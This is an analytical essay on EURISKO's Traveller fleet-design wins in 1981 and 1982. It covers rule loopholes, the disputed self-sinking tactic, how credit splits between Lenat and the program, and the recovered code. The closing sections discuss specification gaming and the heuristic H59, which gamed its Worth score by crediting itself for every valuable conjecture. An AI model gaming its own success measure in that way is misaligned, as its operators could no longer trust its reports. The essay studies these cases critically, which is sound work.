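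The Designers & Dragons index to GDW's magazine lists only three articles under TCS tournaments, two by Kevin Connolly on designing squadrons and one by Leroy Guatney on campaigns. None appears to cover the rule changes, so Housman's proposals may have reached players in some other form, or only at the tournaments he ran.

### A week's notice

Lenat told Johnson that the organisers changed the rules significantly and did not announce the final set until "a week or so" before the 1982 tournament. He said that would not have been enough time for EURISKO to arrive at a winning fleet in the first year.

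The numbers support his second point. At an average of eight minutes per battle, one machine could run about 1,260 battles in a week. EURISKO had fought about 10,000 before its first win. Even with several machines, Lenat would have had little time to review the results and correct mistakes, as he had done each morning.

But Lenat could have started preparing more than a week before the event. The TCS book had given the 1982 tech level a year in advance, so he could have updated the construction rules early. Housman's draft was also in his directory by February. There is no proof that he read or used it, but if he did read it, he knew five months ahead that at least one organiser wanted to end repairs, limit missiles and make lifeboats easier to hit. He would still have had to wait for the late announcement to learn which of those changes had survived and what the final wording allowed.

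## How did EURISKO win again in 1982, and why did it not enter in 1983?

EURISKO won the 1982 tournament with a fleet almost the opposite of its first one, mostly very fast ships with no armour. Lenat planned to enter again in 1983, but by his account the organisers said they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, and he did not enter. The best-known story about the 1982 win is that the fleet destroyed its own damaged ships. The rules make this plausible, but the evidence for it is an article published 27 years later.

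### The second fleet

Lenat's 1983 paper describes the 1982 fleet in little more than a paragraph. Most of the ships were "very fast and completely unarmored", and another design had practically no defence but filled a key role. Experienced players jeered at the fleet, as they had the year before. They again objected to the lack of large weapons, which the rule changes had made much cheaper, and now also to the missing armour. The opponent in the final resigned without firing a shot. Lenat credits this to his "offensive ships", apparently meaning the ones with practically no defence.

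He does not give the number, size or weapons of the ships, and he describes no battle before the final. He first mentions one nearly defenceless ship, then several. Speed is a defence in this game, so the nearly defenceless ships were presumably slow as well as unarmoured, unlike the rest of the fleet.

A full listing of the 1982 fleet would settle such questions, but none has been found. Hobby Pages (2025), a blog that reprints the 1981 designs, says it could not find the 1982 ones. It calls the second fleet "again numerous" without giving a source. GDW's magazine printed the first fleet, but the Designers & Dragons index lists no matching article for the second. A listing might still be in another gaming magazine from 1982, or among the Traveller files in Lenat's old directory at Stanford. Housman's draft, from that directory, dates from five months before the tournament and contains no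 fleet.

One player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* asked to see the "'82 buffered planetoid fleet", but nobody posted it. The description is probably wrong, because a buffered planetoid comes with six points of free armour and so cannot be an unarmoured ship.

### Why speed replaced armour

Lenat doesn't explain the switch, but the rule changes may. Large weapons became cheaper, which probably meant more spinal guns in rival fleets, and even heavy armour had given little protection against those guns in 1981.

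Agility helps against every gun because it is subtracted from the attacker's roll to hit. Suppose a gun needs 6 or more on two dice before any adjustments. Against agility 2, the rating of the main ship in 1981, it needs 8 or more and hits 42% of the time. Against agility 6, it needs 12 and hits about 3% of the time.

Agility also took up less space than before, if power plants are as much smaller at tech level 13 as players report. Leaving out the armour would have freed still more room for engines. Without it, the 1,900-ton escort described earlier could have a power plant more than twice as big, not counting the space needed for extra fuel.

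The ban on repairs may have made small missiles more useful. A player in Pete's forum thread estimated that after about 65 rounds, two fleets of the 1981 type would repair damage as fast as they took it. He also calculated that a crew would need about 43 rounds to restore one type of spinal gun. Without repairs, a gun knocked out by a missile stayed out for the rest of the battle, so the rule that ended the lifeboat trick also helped fleets that won by wearing down the enemy's weapons. This could be one of the new "rule synergies" that Lenat says the changes made possible, though he gives no examples.

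A fleet of fast ships would also have done well against anyone who had copied the 1981 winner. Another player in the thread thought small missile batteries were already nearly useless against good defences at tech level 15, and that one more point off the roll could stop them from hitting at all. The first player thought spinal particle accelerators would become the key weapons against fast frigates. The 1981 fleet had only three of these accelerators, alongside thousands of missile batteries.

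Fast missile ships were not entirely new in 1982. In his draft, Housman complains that small missile ships with cheap computers were using "emergency agility" all the time. In McKinney's later revision, a ship that uses this extra evasion gives up its offensive fire, but Housman's complaint makes sense only if such ships could still attack. He proposed making them fire less accurately.

### What EURISKO kept from 1981

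Many of the program's specific design rules no longer applied, but Lenat says most of its general heuristics about the game still did. The only one he names is "nearly extreme", which he says led quickly to the ship with practically no defence.

This heuristic could survive the new rules because it favours values close to a limit without specifying which limit. In 1981, the search had led to thick armour and low agility, and in 1982 it led in the opposite direction. Such a rule can also shorten the search. Suppose a designer has to set six features of a ship, each with ten possible values. Testing all million combinations in one eight-minute battle each would take about 15 years on one machine. Trying only the values next to the two extremes leaves 64 combinations, which would take less than nine hours.

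The real search did not fit this pattern exactly, since most ships in the 1982 fleet had no armour, which is an extreme value rather than a nearly extreme one. Lenat also reports no second search from scratch under the new rules, so nobody can measure how much time the old heuristics saved. But his explanation fits the late announcement of the rules. Johnson, who interviewed him two years later, also attributes the second win to heuristics general enough to apply to new versions of the game.

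The other entrants could have learned from 1981 too. A player in Pete's thread argued that by 1982 they had "every scrap of information" and a full year to study the game. Spreadsheets already ran on home computers, and a second player recalled that the TCS book recommended an adding machine and suggested programming a home computer. The same player replied that few people would spend weeks on the calculations, and that practice opponents were scarce.

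The late announcement may even have helped Lenat. Players who had prepared fleets under the old rules had about a week to revise them, probably by hand, while Lenat could leave a simulator running every night.

### The ship that ended the final

Lenat doesn't explain why a ship with almost no defence persuaded the finalist to give up. One possible reason is that a ship still fires in the round when the enemy destroys it. A designer can therefore spend almost everything on weapons and build the ship to fire a single large volley. Its owner can keep it safe in the reserve until that volley would decide the battle.

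Players noticed that the 1982 fleet had no large weapons, so its ship may have been a specialist like the Quellers of 1981, but with many small weapons instead of a spinal gun. An opponent who worked out what its volley would do to his line could then have resigned at once. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain how the finalist learned what the ship could do.

### Did the fleet sink its own ships?

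The story that EURISKO's damaged ships sank themselves goes back at least to Gladwell (2009), in *How David Beats Goliath*, a *New Yorker* article about how underdogs win. Gladwell writes that fleet agility had become a measure of success under the new rules, and he quotes Lenat as saying that any damaged ship would sink itself, which would raise the fleet's agility again. In a blog post about the article, also titled *How David Beats Goliath*, the game designer Koster reproduces a passage that lists this among the solutions Lenat called "socially horrifying".

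Earlier accounts of the tournaments, including Johnson's and the one in Lenat's 1983 paper, do not mention the tactic. K. Eric Drexler covers both wins in *Engines of Creation*, in a passage that Munn and colleagues quoted in 1995, but says only that the second fleet was very different. One player in Pete's thread includes "shoot your own slowest boat" in a list of Lenat's ideas, but he gives no source and may have been repeating Gladwell.

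High Guard has a rule that could make the tactic worthwhile. The more agile fleet gets an initiative bonus, but one slow ship can lose it for the whole fleet, even from the reserve. McKinney gives the example of three ships with agility 5, 5 and 1, which lose the bonus to three ships with agility 2. Damage to a ship's manoeuvre drive can lower its agility. The 1980 edition may have worded the rule differently.

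Suppose Lenat had 60 ships with agility 6, and his opponent had 20 with agility 4. Lenat would get the bonus for agility and another for having more ships in the line. If a hit then cut the agility of one of Lenat's ships to 2, the opponent would get the agility bonus instead. The table is based on the players rolling again after a tie.

| State of Lenat's fleet | Fleet agility | Lenat's bonus | Opponent's bonus | Lenat's chance of the initiative |
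|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 6 | +2 | 0 | 81% |
| One ship slowed to agility 2 | 2 | +1 | +1 | 50% |
| Slow ship destroyed | 6 | +2 | 0 | 81% |

By sinking the damaged ship, Lenat would lose less than 2% of his fleet and regain a large advantage in the initiative. If the rules had used average agility, the damaged ship would have lowered the fleet's average only from 6 to 5.93, so he would have kept the bonus and had no reason to sink it.

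The initiative matters because the side that wins it chooses the range. A player in Pete's thread calculated that a frigate with a missile bay would need about 60 rounds to destroy ten fighters at long range and 120 at short range. A fleet that relied on missiles might therefore do twice as much damage per round by staying at long range.

However, the losses from this tactic would soon grow. If hits slowed ten ships instead of one, restoring the bonus would mean giving up a sixth of the fleet. Those ships could still have fired and drawn fire away from the others. Unarmoured ships would also suffer more damage from each hit, so a player might have to make this choice often.

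The ban on repairs would have made sinking a damaged ship more attractive, because a slowed ship could not regain its speed. In McKinney's text, a crew in the reserve can repair a drive by rolling 9 or more on two dice, a 28% chance on each attempt. The tactic would have been pointless for the 1981 fleet, which included ten ships with agility 0 from the start, so the story fits only the second tournament.

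It is less clear how a player could have removed a ship under the rules. McKinney's firing rules let ships shoot only at the enemy, so they don't support the forum version in which Lenat shoots his own boat. Housman's draft comes closer to the story because it would have let a player abandon a damaged ship, which would no longer count in the battle. BE, one of the draft's two readers, added that only ships in the battle line or the reserve, or on a strafing run, should count towards fleet agility. With that change, a player could have restored the fleet's rating by abandoning the slow ship without destroying it.

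Housman's proposal for strafing runs would also have made fleet agility matter more, because the runs required a two-point advantage. In the example above, the opponent's ships could have made such runs once the damage lowered Lenat's fleet agility from 6 to 2. Lenat could have prevented this by abandoning the slow ship. It would have counted as a loss in an unfinished game, but losing one ship in sixty would have been a small penalty. These proposals fit Gladwell's description of the new rules fairly well, although no source confirms that the organisers adopted them.

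The tactic was therefore plausible, but Gladwell's article is a weak source for what happened. In a passage reproduced on the blog Bayou Renaissance Man (2009), Lenat compares the 1981 ships to "P.T. boats", the small torpedo boats of the Second World War. He recalls that the ships had no defence or mobility, but only the lack of mobility matches the published designs. He may have confused them with the 1982 fleet, which had no armour.

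According to the same passage, EURISKO ran on a hundred computers for ten hours a night for about a month. That would be about 30,000 hours of machine time, 23 times the 1,300 hours in Lenat's paper.

The 1983 paper does not mention a ship sinking itself, but this is only weak evidence against the story because Lenat wrote so little about the second fleet. He revised the paper about three months after the tournament and described odd loopholes in it, such as the crew trick, so the tactic would have fit naturally. He may have left it out because it played no part in the real battles. No ship took damage in the final, and EURISKO could have found the tactic in a simulation without Lenat needing it at the tournament. The story may well be based on a real idea, but there is no good evidence that he used it in play.

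It is also easy to confuse the self-sinking ship with two others that a reader might call sacrificial.

| Ship | Year | What it did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeboat | 1981 | Stayed in the line alone, almost impossible to hit, while other ships made repairs | Lenat's 1983 paper |
| Nearly defenceless ship | 1982 | Threatened the enemy enough to make the finalist resign | Lenat's 1983 paper |
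| Damaged ship that sinks itself | 1982 | Restored the agility of the rest of the fleet by leaving it | Gladwell's 2009 article |

The lifeboat was useful because it survived. The nearly defenceless ship might have been lost after firing, but Lenat does not say it sank itself.

### Plans for a third fleet

Lenat expected to compete again in July 1983. In his paper, last revised in October 1982, he wrote that the new rules would ban drop tanks and make other changes that would "force a complete redesign", and that he looked forward to the challenge. The organisers had evidently settled or announced part of the 1983 rules nine months ahead, much earlier than he remembered them doing for 1982.

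The ban would have hurt a fleet of fast ships. Suppose a ship's equipment fills 7,000 tons and it carries its jump fuel outside in drop tanks. If the tournament still required a jump of three parsecs, carrying the fuel inside would require a 10,000-ton hull, because jump fuel takes up 30% of the total. With the same power to spare, the ship's agility would fall from 6 to about 4. Lenat's remark about a complete redesign suggests that his 1982 fleet had used drop tanks, which players say were still legal.

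He could have turned to battle riders, which are warships without jump drives that travel inside a larger ship. A player in the 1981 tournament thread thought only fleets with battle riders were serious contenders in TCS. The scheduled rise to tech level 14 would have changed the costs again, so a third tournament would have been another real test of the heuristics EURISKO had learned.

Lenat thought EURISKO had benefited from its lack of common sense, since other designers followed ideas about real navies that didn't suit the game. He joked that "perhaps we will know that the program has 'arrived'" when it first fails to win. A loss might have meant that EURISKO had begun to share the other designers' preconceptions.

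### The request to stay away

In 1984, Lenat told Johnson that the organisers had been "very unhappy" about the second win and had "basically asked us not to compete again". They said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. He did not want that, so he withdrew. If his paper reflected his plans when he revised it, the organisers probably made the request between October 1982 and July 1983.

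Later accounts of the threat differ slightly. Drexler also says the organisers threatened to cancel the competition if Lenat entered and won. A magazine article quoted in the 1981 tournament thread says they threatened to cancel it if he entered at all. Hobby Pages says only that they asked him not to take part. None of these accounts quotes anyone from GDW, so it is unclear who made the threat, how formal it was, or whether the organisers would have described it the same way.

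Johnson writes that EURISKO "retired undefeated". Each tournament had six rounds, so it fought at most twelve battles, several of which ended in early resignations.

It is also unclear what happened to the tournaments. Django Upton, who took part in the 1995 discussion with Munn, remembered thinking when he read Drexler's account that it explained why they "stopped so soon". But Lenat's withdrawal should have removed the reason for stopping them. A player in the 1981 tournament thread wrote that in "later years" fleets gave up drop tanks but followed similar design principles, often against opponents who still built ships that were too large. If he was right, the tournaments continued after EURISKO left, and small ships still did well. He gave no dates or names of winners.

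### Patch, exclude or stop

The organisers first tried to deal with Lenat's fleet by changing the rules. The changes made many of his 1981 designs useless but also created new opportunities, some of which he found before anyone else. Every entrant had to adjust, including people who had never used the loopholes. The scheduled rise in tech level would have made them redesign their fleets anyway, so the rule changes added less work than it might seem. Announcing them late did more harm, because players had little time to study them.

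Asking Lenat to leave was quicker and affected only one entrant, but it left the loopholes open to other players. The runner-up in 1981 had brought a similar fleet, and GDW had published Lenat's designs for anyone to copy. But the organisers may have cared more about giving people a good game than about closing every loophole, and most of Lenat's battles in 1981 had ended within minutes.

Ending the tournaments would have stopped everyone from exploiting the rules, but it would also have punished every other player and deprived GDW of an event that promoted its books. The threat to end them worked because Lenat had little to gain from a third win. He could have entered and hoped to lose, but by his account the organisers had asked him not to compete.

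Derek Wildstar, another participant in the 1995 discussion, suggested that GDW should have published the winning designs and let players look for a fleet that could beat them. He did not know that GDW had already published the first one. Lenat still won in 1982, but that was a poor test of Wildstar's idea because the rules had changed and Lenat brought a completely different fleet. Wildstar also thought that more room for manoeuvre would have given a skilled commander a chance against a better fleet.

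He wondered whether GDW would have barred a person who had won twice with fleets designed without a computer. Lenat's account does not settle this, because he does not specify whether the organisers objected to his program or to the fleets it helped him build.

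## How much of the success was the program's own?

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program ran all night, and each morning he deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He said the program came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the rest. He also caught errors in the program's rules that would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time" before EURISKO corrected them itself.

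### What the 60/40 split leaves out

Lenat shows no calculation behind the 60/40 split. His remark that neither could have won alone would, if anything, suggest an even one. Economists often divide credit with the Shapley value, which averages what each partner adds over every order in which the partners could join. If Lenat comes first, he wins nothing until the program is added, so the program gets all the credit. In the other order he gets all of it, so each averages 50%. His split is best read as his impression of who did more of the work.

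The estimate of Lenat's share at 60% also seems to cover only the work done once the program was running. Lenat had already supplied the starting fleet and typed in the 146 units that described the game. In the same paper, he concludes that a suitable way of representing knowledge matters even more to a discovery program than finding new heuristics. EURISKO could add to its own representation, but Lenat had built most of it. Counting that work would raise his share well above 60%.

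The morning reviews are harder to assess. If the program ran about 10,000 battles over roughly 30 nights before the first tournament, it ran more than 300 between one review and the next. It chose the designs for those battles and learned from the results without Lenat. However, the changes he made each morning affected everything the program did the following night. When several rules applied to a task, EURISKO chose the one with the higher Worth, other things being equal, so rewarding a rule made the program use it more often. Deleting a bad rule saved time, and Lenat had only about a month, so a mistake left uncorrected for three nights would have wasted a tenth of the search.

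Lenat could also steer the program in less obvious ways. EURISKO kept a model of each user's interests and used it when choosing topics and tasks. If a user typed a request, the program placed it on an agenda at very high priority. Lenat does not say how often he made such requests while the program was designing fleets.

Lenat tended to reward rules he understood, so the surviving rules he describes in print were probably clearer and more sensible than the program's average output. He may also have thrown out some useful rules because they looked absurd, although the strange fleet he took to San Mateo suggests he tolerated a good deal of absurdity.

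Lenat had never played TCS, so he could not have drawn on experience of the game. But he had to read the rulebooks very closely to turn them into data and code, which is a good way to find loopholes. To enter the rule for crew hits, for example, he had to state the rounding exactly, and he might have noticed the advantage of a crew of 101 himself. Lenat credits the program with this discovery, and he may well be right, but nobody has published a record of the runs that would confirm it.

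We can't tell from Lenat's motives whether 40% is too much or too little credit for the program, if the figure is wrong at all. Some readers suspect it is too much because he was promoting EURISKO, which did give him a reason to make it look good. But he also had a reason to take credit himself, and he claimed the larger share.

### Would any simulator have been enough?

The main sceptical argument is that the wins owed more to the nature of TCS than to EURISKO. The designs of the two fleets decided most battles, and the rules were precise enough for a computer to play both sides. A program that simulated thousands of battles and kept the winning designs might therefore have done just as well without learning any heuristics.

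Simulation gave Lenat a huge advantage in practice battles. A tournament battle typically took three hours, so 10,000 of them would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. A keen player who fought one practice battle every weekend would fight about 50 a year. Even a crude search might have found something that such a player had missed.

Lenat partly supports this argument. He writes that the space of possible designs should be too large for other methods, but explains that he means only too large for a person to search by hand. His example is DENDRAL, a program that worked out the possible structures of molecules. It often found structures missing from published lists that chemists believed were complete, because it went through the possibilities systematically and did not tire. Lenat calls this tirelessness one of the machine's big advantages over a person, and says it is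 no accident that the fleet search took more than a thousand hours.

The designers also used a computer, but their linear programming produced a fleet of 20 behemoths. This shows that using a computer wasn't enough to design a good TCS fleet if the model of combat was poor. It doesn't show that a simple search using a good simulator would have failed too, because linear programming is different from fighting simulated battles and keeping the winners.

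Lenat's work on computer chips gives a rough comparison between systematic search and heuristics. His team first searched systematically for new three-dimensional circuits and by luck found a compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. After they went back to heuristics, rules about symmetry "almost immediately" produced a simple device that computes two logical functions at once. This suggests that heuristics can help a great deal, but Lenat does not report how many designs each method tried, and good designs may be more or less common among chips than among fleets. He says that about one in 500 plausible chip designs was interesting, but he does not give the same figure for fleets, which would be the most useful number to have.

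Lenat used his experience with EURISKO to work out which subjects suit such a program, then used those criteria to explain its successes. He calls this argument "admittedly circular" and says that only further research could test the claims.

### Does "look for extremes" explain the fleet?

A second sceptical argument is that EURISKO needed only one good idea, which was to look at extreme designs. The program had a general heuristic for studying extremes, and its work on fleets then produced the narrower "nearly extreme" rule. Much of the 1981 fleet fits this argument, since its main ships had the most armour the rules allowed, very little agility and no large guns. The 1982 fleet also had extreme features, though different ones.

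However, the losing fleets were also extreme, so looking for extremes was not enough to find a winning one. Twenty ships built around the largest available guns, for example, are an extreme design. The hard part is knowing which features to set high and which to set low. If a ship has 50 features with two settings each, there are 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, or about a thousand trillion, which is more than anyone could have tested.

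The problem would be much easier if each feature helped or hurt regardless of the others. A designer could then test them one at a time, and 50 reliable comparisons would be enough. The actual difficulty was somewhere between these two cases. Some features of a ship depend on each other, such as agility and the size of the power plant, but "more armour is better" held across a wide range of designs. "Look for extremes" plus a simulator might therefore account for most of the main ship's design.

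The "extremes" explanation accounts less well for the smaller tricks. A single laser battery carried as padding is neither the most nor the fewest a ship can have. A crew of 101 is useful because of one boundary in the rules, not because it is large or small. To find these tricks, the program had to try particular values and check the results. A simple search could do the same if it was allowed to change those values, so the tricks don't count against the argument that any simulator would have been enough.

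### What the other players found

The runner-up in 1981 had a fleet similar to Lenat's but presumably had no program like EURISKO. If so, a person could find the main idea, heavy armour and many small weapons, without such a program.

Evidence from outside Lenat's papers, which is rare in this debate, points the same way. Housman reported asteroid hulls, missiles and padding from the whole year's tournaments. Some players may have copied these ideas after San Mateo, since GDW published Lenat's designs that year, but the report still favours the sceptics.

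The fleet may still have been hard to design. Most entrants at San Mateo had played the game, yet they brought battleships. Lenat had not played it, and his fleet was more extreme than the runner-up's and also had a lifeboat. At the least, EURISKO made up for his lack of experience. The lifeboat decided the final, so it was probably the program's most valuable discovery, if the program really found it by accident in a simulated battle.

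Lenat's attitude may also have contributed to the success. Some Traveller players wanted a believable navy, but Lenat writes that his goal was to win the tournament, "not break new ground in real warfare". A more cautious person might have deleted a design that used 75 slow asteroids full of missiles.

### How much does the second win prove?

The second win makes luck an unlikely explanation. If every battle were a coin toss, a player would win six in a row once in 64 tries and twelve in a row once in 4,096. To have an even chance of winning all twelve, a player needs about a 94% chance of winning each battle. Lenat's fleets must have been much better than most of those they met.

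It is weaker evidence of what made them better. The usual argument for EURISKO is that the rules changed at short notice and the program adapted by using general heuristics it had learned the year before. Alex_Altair, Dixon-Luinenburg and cubefox tell the story this way in their entry on EURISKO for the discussion site LessWrong, and say the rules changed one week before the competition. Their version is a later summary, so it adds no independent support to Lenat's account.

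A simpler program could also have adapted if its owner had changed the rules in the simulator and run the search again. One machine could run about 1,260 battles in a week, enough to test each of the 450 single changes to a ship nearly three times. Lenat also knew the game much better by then and could have started work early. The second win is therefore good evidence that Lenat and his simulator could deal with new rules, but weak evidence that he won because of the learned heuristics.

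Alex_Altair and colleagues point out that EURISKO was greatly limited by the need for somebody to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics for every subject. This led Lenat to start Cyc, a very large database of common-sense knowledge. If a program needs that much preparation for each subject, more of the credit belongs to the person who prepares it. Still, the 146 units for TCS described the game, which is much less than knowing how to win it.

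On the present evidence, the simulator and the large number of battles probably explain more of the success than the learning of heuristics does. If Lenat's account is accurate, EURISKO did learn heuristics, and this learning may have made the search much faster, but nothing published shows that it was necessary for the search.

### The lost code

For about forty years, nobody outside Lenat's circle could examine the program. He published papers about EURISKO but not its code, and when people asked for it in later decades, he said he had not kept a copy. Some sceptics questioned more than the division of credit and doubted whether the program had done what he described.

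*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how the code was found. On 24 November 2023, a programmer known as White_Flame was discussing Lenat's doctoral thesis in an online chat. On page 337 of the thesis, Lenat had named AM's files, said where they were on a Stanford computer and invited readers to "steal" them. Because "AM" is useless as a search term, White_Flame searched for the unusual file names and found Lenat's old directory, which held AM, EURISKO and files about Traveller.

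The directory was in SAILDART, an archive of backup files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. The files come from 229 reels of magnetic tape covering 1972 to 1990. A password protected Lenat's files until he died in August 2023, so earlier searches missed them.

White_Flame thought the code might be complete, and posted a rough guide to the files on 2 January 2024. According to a later, undated update, another user, seveno4, had run EURISKO "with almost no changes". This was possible because volunteers had revived Medley Interlisp, a modern descendant of the programming system that Lenat used on his Xerox machines. Sengul (2024) describes how the group, which includes some of the original developers, received the source code from the company Venue and adapted it to run on modern computers.

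In the short instructions that seveno4 published with Lenat's recovered program, the user installs Medley, compiles and loads the code, turns on the graphics with the "Snazzy" command, and starts the program with a number from 0 to 100 that controls how much it prints. The instructions don't mention Traveller or explain how to start a fleet search.

EURISKO existed and still runs, which answers the most extreme doubts, but this does not show that it could design a winning fleet. A new fleet search would also need the game's 146 units and the battle simulation code, and it is unclear whether these survive in working order. The Traveller files include Housman's draft of rule changes, TCS.MOD, but White_Flame's account does not list the others. Lenat ran the fleet search on Xerox personal computers, while the archive comes from the laboratory's backup tapes, so he may never have copied some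 of the results across.

It is also unclear whether anyone has repeated the fleet-design runs, during or before 2025 and 2026. White_Flame expected that people would get the code running but would have to redesign it completely to develop it further.

The surviving files might still settle some questions about credit without a new run. Each EURISKO unit has slots for its creator and time of creation, so if the "nearly extreme" rule survives as a unit, its record should show whether Lenat or the program created it. The record would not be conclusive, because Lenat sometimes improved the program's work by hand. He says he did this with most of its concepts in number theory, for example by replacing a slow factoring method with a fast one. But if the tapes hold several versions of the same file, comparing them might show whether a change appeared overnight or in the morning.

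### A test that could settle it

A researcher could still test the sceptics' main argument, even if the original Traveller files are gone. They could give several simple search methods the same task as EURISKO and the same number of battles, about 10,000, and compare the fleets they produce.

The researcher would first write a simulator for the 1981 rules, including all the limits on what a fleet could contain. It would have to allow repairs and let either side withdraw behind a lifeboat, since the threat of doing this won the final. The losses Lenat reported for his typical battle would provide a rough check. If the simulator gave a very different result for the published 1981 fleet against 20 battleships, something would be wrong with the simulator, the battleships or Lenat's figures.

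Each method would start with the same information and follow the same construction rules, with no human help during the run.

| Method | How it produces the next fleet | What success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | Draws a new legal design at random | Good fleets were common |
| Hill climbing | Makes one small change to the best fleet so far | Small improvements added up |
| Evolutionary algorithm | Combines and mutates the best members of a population | Useful features had to be combined, but the program didn't need to learn rules |
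| EURISKO without Lenat | Uses its heuristics and learns new ones | The program could have found a good fleet by itself |

The success of random search depends on how common good fleets are. If a fraction *f* of legal designs is good enough to win, the chance that 10,000 random draws include at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>10,000</sup>. This chance reaches 50% when about one design in 14,400 is good enough. If the rate were one in 500, as Lenat reports for plausible chip designs, the search would find about 20 good fleets. If it were one in a billion, the search would almost certainly find none.

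Hill climbing can use each battle more efficiently, but dice rolls make its comparisons unreliable. If a change improves a fleet enough to beat the old version 60% of the time, a single battle would give the wrong answer 40% of the time. Taking the majority result of 25 battles would cut this to about 15%, but it would limit the program to 400 comparisons in total, fewer than the 450 single changes available for one ship. A simulator that used average results instead of dice would avoid the problem. The researcher should try both kinds of simulator.

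An evolutionary algorithm might keep 50 fleets at once. If each fleet started five battles against others per generation, each generation would use 250 battles, and the budget would allow 40 generations. After each one, the program would replace the worst fleets with mutated combinations of the best. It might combine one fleet's heavy armour with another's lifeboat, whereas hill climbing would have to find those two features one after the other.

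The researcher should then test the final fleets against opponents that none of the searches had used. Most would be fleets of about 20 battleships, with a few armoured missile fleets like the runner-up's. A fleet needs to win about 89% of its battles to have an even chance of winning six in a row. About 420 test battles would measure its success rate to within three percentage points. The researcher would also need to repeat each search perhaps 30 times, because one successful run could be luck.

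If hill climbing reached that standard in most runs, EURISKO's learning would have been unnecessary for the first win, even if it had helped. If the three simple methods nearly always failed and EURISKO succeeded without Lenat, the program would deserve much more than 40% of the credit. If EURISKO also failed alone but succeeded when a person reviewed its rules each morning, Lenat's claim that neither he nor the program could have won alone would look right. The reviewers in that last test would need to be people who had never heard of the 1981 fleet.

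The researcher would face a similar problem, because anyone who knows that small missiles and asteroid hulls won could easily favour them when deciding which features the search may change. To avoid this, the researcher could take every option from the rulebooks and publish the list before starting any runs.

A second experiment could test whether the learned heuristics helped in 1982. Nobody has the complete rules for that year, but an exact copy isn't necessary. The researcher could raise the tech level to 13, ban repairs, and allow only 1,260 battles, about what one machine could have fought in a week. One copy of EURISKO would start with the general rules it had learned under the 1981 conditions, and another without them. If both did equally well, that would be evidence against Lenat's explanation of the second win.

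## What does the case show about optimisers and written rules?

The two wins are good evidence that a search program can find consequences of written rules that their writers did not foresee. Lenat wanted to win and was happy to use loopholes, so the wins are poor evidence that such a program will work against the person who runs it.

### Loopholes, not naval insights

Lenat described EURISKO's findings as anomalies, chance interactions among rules and unrealistic loopholes, and thought that little of what it found might apply to real naval design. He saw this as an advantage for the tournament. He argued that nobody can capture reality fully in about a hundred pages of rules, and that a program could search for the flaws left behind.

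Douglas Lenat, who created EURISKO, argued that a discovery program can't go beyond the knowledge in its simulator. With a simulator built on Newton's physics, it may rediscover Newton's laws but not Einstein's. EURISKO fought its battles in a simulator of the TCS rules, so it could only learn about those rules. For example, High Guard let a small ship carry thick armour as cheaply, for its size, as a giant one. No simulated battle could have shown that this was unrealistic.

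Lenat thought EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped it by leaving it with few preconceptions, while most other entrants designed their fleets by analogy with real navies. *Rules and Game Conventions* quotes his 2009 explanation to Gladwell that any finite set of rules is a very incomplete approximation of reality, and that the other entrants were filling the holes with realistic answers.

"Filling the holes" describes some loopholes better than others. High Guard mentioned magazines but had no rules for them, so a player who assumed that missiles would run out was filling a hole. But the rule for crew hits gave a definite answer for every crew size, and anyone could have worked out that a crew of 101 was much better than a crew of 99. Most players had no reason to check, because nobody who thinks about real ships expects two extra sailors to matter.

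Reasoning from real navies makes the search much smaller. If a designer's knowledge of real ships leaves only three sensible values out of ten for each of a ship's 50 or so features, less than one in 10<sup>26</sup> of the possible designs remains. This works well for someone who can fight only a few practice battles, provided the game resembles real naval combat. It fails when the best designs are among those that looked too silly to try. Lenat could run thousands of simulated battles, so he could let the program try some of these silly-looking designs.

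A lack of preconceptions is probably only part of the explanation, though. EURISKO did start with one, a conventional fleet, and moved away from it because other designs kept winning the simulated battles. The runner-up, who presumably had ordinary common sense, also brought heavily armoured ships with few large weapons.

### Three gaps

People who call the fleets unrealistic, unsporting or a warning about AI are talking about different gaps:

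- **Rules and real warfare.** The rules allowed things that could not happen in a real battle.
- **Rules and the organisers' wishes.** The rules allowed fleets that the organisers did not want to see win.
- **The program's objective and its operator's wish.** A program may achieve what its operator asked for without giving the operator what he or she wanted.

The fleets exploited differences between the rules and real warfare, but such differences are not always faults. GDW restored the winner's whole fleet after every battle, which no navy can do, because a knockout tournament works better that way. Players may also dislike a realistic result. Small, cheap craft have threatened battleships in real wars, but players who enjoy designing battleships may not want to lose to them.

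The organisers' wishes are harder to establish, because no surviving document from before the 1981 tournament sets them out. The evidence from afterwards is mixed. The organisers changed the rules and later asked Lenat not to return, but GDW also printed his designs, and the win brought the title of honorary admiral in the Traveller navy. Housman's complaints were specific, but he was only one organiser. The organisers may not have known what they disliked until they saw it in play, a common problem for people who write rules.

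EURISKO's objective closely matched what Lenat wanted. He wanted to win by any legal means, and the program searched for legal fleets that won battles. The match was not perfect, because EURISKO tested its fleets against each other in Lenat's version of the rules. A serious mistake in his code might have produced a fleet that won only in the simulator, but the results at San Mateo suggest that he made none.

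By contrast, Lenat reports that H59, a heuristic made by EURISKO, reached a Worth of 999 by listing itself among the discoverers of every valuable new conjecture. H59 found nothing useful itself, so the program's measure of success no longer matched what Lenat wanted.

Whether a program's objective matches what its operator wants depends on the operator as well as the program. If a navy had paid Lenat to study real tactics with the same program and rules, the 1981 fleet would have been a failure, because real ships run out of missiles. Lenat's own wish to win also had a limit that he never gave the program. He withdrew when the organisers said that a third win would end the tournaments, whereas a program whose only objective was to win would have kept competing.

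### Is it "specification gaming"?

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a well-known list of cases in which AI systems gamed their objectives. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public copy of the list, defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The list has two entries for EURISKO, one on the fleets and one on the self-crediting heuristic.

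The entry on the fleets correctly states that EURISKO won two years in a row by exploiting loopholes. But most of the 1981 ships had very thick armour and most of the 1982 ships were very fast, so the entry's example of "a very large number of stationary and defenseless ships" describes neither fleet.

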